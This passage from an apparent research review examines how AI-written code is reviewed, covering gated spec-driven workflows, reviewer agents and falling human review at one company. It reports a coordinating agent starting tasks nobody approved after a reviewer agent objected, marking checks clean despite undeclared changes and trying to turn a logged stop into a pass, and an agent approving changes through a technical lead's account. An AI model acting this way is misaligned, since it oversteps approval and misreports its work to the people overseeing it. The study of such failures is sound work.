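The outcome was better in the TiCoder study described earlier, in which developers marked individual test results as right or wrong. It may be easier to say what a refund should be on 10 July than to judge a statement that covers every date.

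Some evidence also comes from models acting as reviewers. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gave AI reviewers the coding agent's record of its decisions, failed attempts and test runs. This helped them find problems, though how much depended on how the record was presented. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers found between 0% and 100% of planted bugs, depending partly on how much specialist knowledge the bug involved. If a bug broke an unwritten convention, reviewers couldn't detect it from the code alone. A human reviewer who doesn't know how the company counts days would have the same difficulty with the refund function.

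Many companies now sell tools that save an agent's prompts and actions for reviewers. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) reviewed 50 announcements, policies and essays about changes to code review. They found complaints in 22 of them that the decisions behind agents' code get lost, but found no tests of whether session records help reviewers find defects. They plan an experiment in which developers will review a change with no extra information, with the original prompt, with a short summary of the reasons, or with the full record.

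### What did a gated workflow record?

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined the records of nine projects they had done with Claude Code. Four were software, and the others were books, research material and the paper itself.

Their workflow has six stages: a decision record, a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. The user has to approve each document before the next stage starts, and a reviewing agent checks it for a fixed list of defects. During execution, a coordinating agent gives each task to another agent, with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the coordinator compares the files in the project folder with an earlier inventory. The work is supposed to stop if any file has changed that wasn't listed in a task.

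The record contains the options the user rejected, the evidence for technical claims, and a check for each step of the plan. A log lists completed tasks, departures from the plan, and problems that an agent noticed but was not allowed to fix. The record and log were enough to resume interrupted work, and Abdo and Brom could often use them to trace an unexpected change to its origin.

The reviewing agent reported at least one blocking defect in the first version of 15 of the 20 documents it reviewed. The most common defects were unsupported technical claims and subjective acceptance criteria. Eight findings concerned earlier decisions that the specification didn't cover. The workflow exposed these breaks in traceability before any work depended on them. However, nobody checked whether the findings were real defects or counted the defects the agent missed.

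The file check flagged 11 of 247 blocks. A cloud storage program caused six of these flags by altering files, and an agent carrying out a task caused only one. Work stopped in four cases.

A more serious problem occurred in one of the books, where the gates did not stop the coordinator from starting work without clear approval. The coordinator asked whether to replace a chapter's figures, took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them. The coordinator edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking. The authors later had the change reversed.

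In the same book, agents noted during four tasks that the text never referred to two of the figures. The coordinator copied the note into the log each time, but nobody acted on it until the authors read the chapter. The nine logs contain 430 notes about problems, so a log can record an error without bringing it to anyone's attention.

The record wasn't always accurate either. The coordinator marked some blocks as clean although they contained undeclared changes. Once it tried to change a logged stop to a pass, but edited the wrong line. Almost all the controls were instructions the model was supposed to follow, whereas ordinary code can block work that fails a check. Abdo and Brom suggest moving the checks into such code but haven't tested this.

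They also designed the workflow, were its only users and had Claude Code analyse the logs. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the workflow prevented errors or helped anyone find them faster.

Infobip's phased workflow is designed to keep the record short. After a planning discussion, a person reduces it to the decisions they have validated, and later phases use only this summary. Each task lists its goal, the relevant code, its acceptance criteria and how to check the result, and is small enough for one fresh session. If a task is badly defined, the person corrects the definition instead of patching the code.

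A reviewer might well find it easier to check a small change against its own criteria than to review a large one, but this claim is based on the team's experience. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that there are no established metrics. They suggest some possible measures, such as the success rate per session and how often people have to correct the instructions, but neither of these would show whether reviewers find more errors.

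### What happened to review when a company doubled its output?

Reviewers have less time for each change when agents produce more code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output per active developer roughly doubled by the tenth month. Total pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

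The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%. An approval without a comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change carefully and had nothing to say.

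The usual signs of faulty code did not increase. Pull requests that undid earlier work became a slightly smaller share of the total. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.78). The increase in bug fixes therefore seems to reflect more activity in general.

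He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality didn't decline. The follow-up measure matches fixes by author and project rather than by file, so it misses fixes by other developers and counts unrelated ones. Developers' bug fixes also grew faster than their pull requests overall, and the data don't show whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

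An unnoticed bug doesn't lead to a reversal or a fix. If a company notices 60% of 100 defects and later 40% of 150, it records 60 both times. The company in the study reduced human review during it, so stable counts of reversals and fixes can't rule out an increase in unnoticed errors.

The study shows that people who design workflows can't assume reviewers will have time to read more documents. It doesn't compare structured workflows with other ways of working.

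### Is a short specification quicker to judge than a long change?

Defenders of specifications reply that the documents should replace much of the code review instead of adding to it. Some of the tool makers interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said that reading a concise specification had reduced their mental load for this reason. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At that volume, a developer who doesn't read a specification may realistically read almost nothing. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) reports that most pull requests by agents already receive no review.

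Specifications can be short enough for people to review. In the active projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the median length was 673 words, which takes about three minutes to read. But a typical project had 19 specifications, and several tool users complained that long ones written by agents were hard to read. In existing systems, the specification can be longer than the code.

The defenders' argument is strongest when the rules are wrong, as with the 30-day month that someone in accounts could correct in seconds. If the rule is right but the code breaks it, reading the specification won't reveal the error. Someone has to compare the code with the specification or write a test that does. The programmers who missed incorrect assertions also show that even a short statement can be hard to judge, at least when it is written as code.

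Orderly documents may also make people trust code more than they should. One participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues assumed a solution was correct because the tests and automatic checks had passed. Incomplete explanations had a similar effect in the experiment where people judged assertions. Neither experiment tested a full set of workflow documents, so the size of this risk is unknown.

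A recorded approval doesn't guarantee that a person looked at the change. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology startup that began requiring approval from someone other than the author. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under this rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

People with limited time may do better to read the acceptance criteria closely than to skim every document. In interviews by Agarwal and colleagues, most of the practitioners who set or checked these criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. This is only an association, and the practitioners may have missed errors without knowing it.
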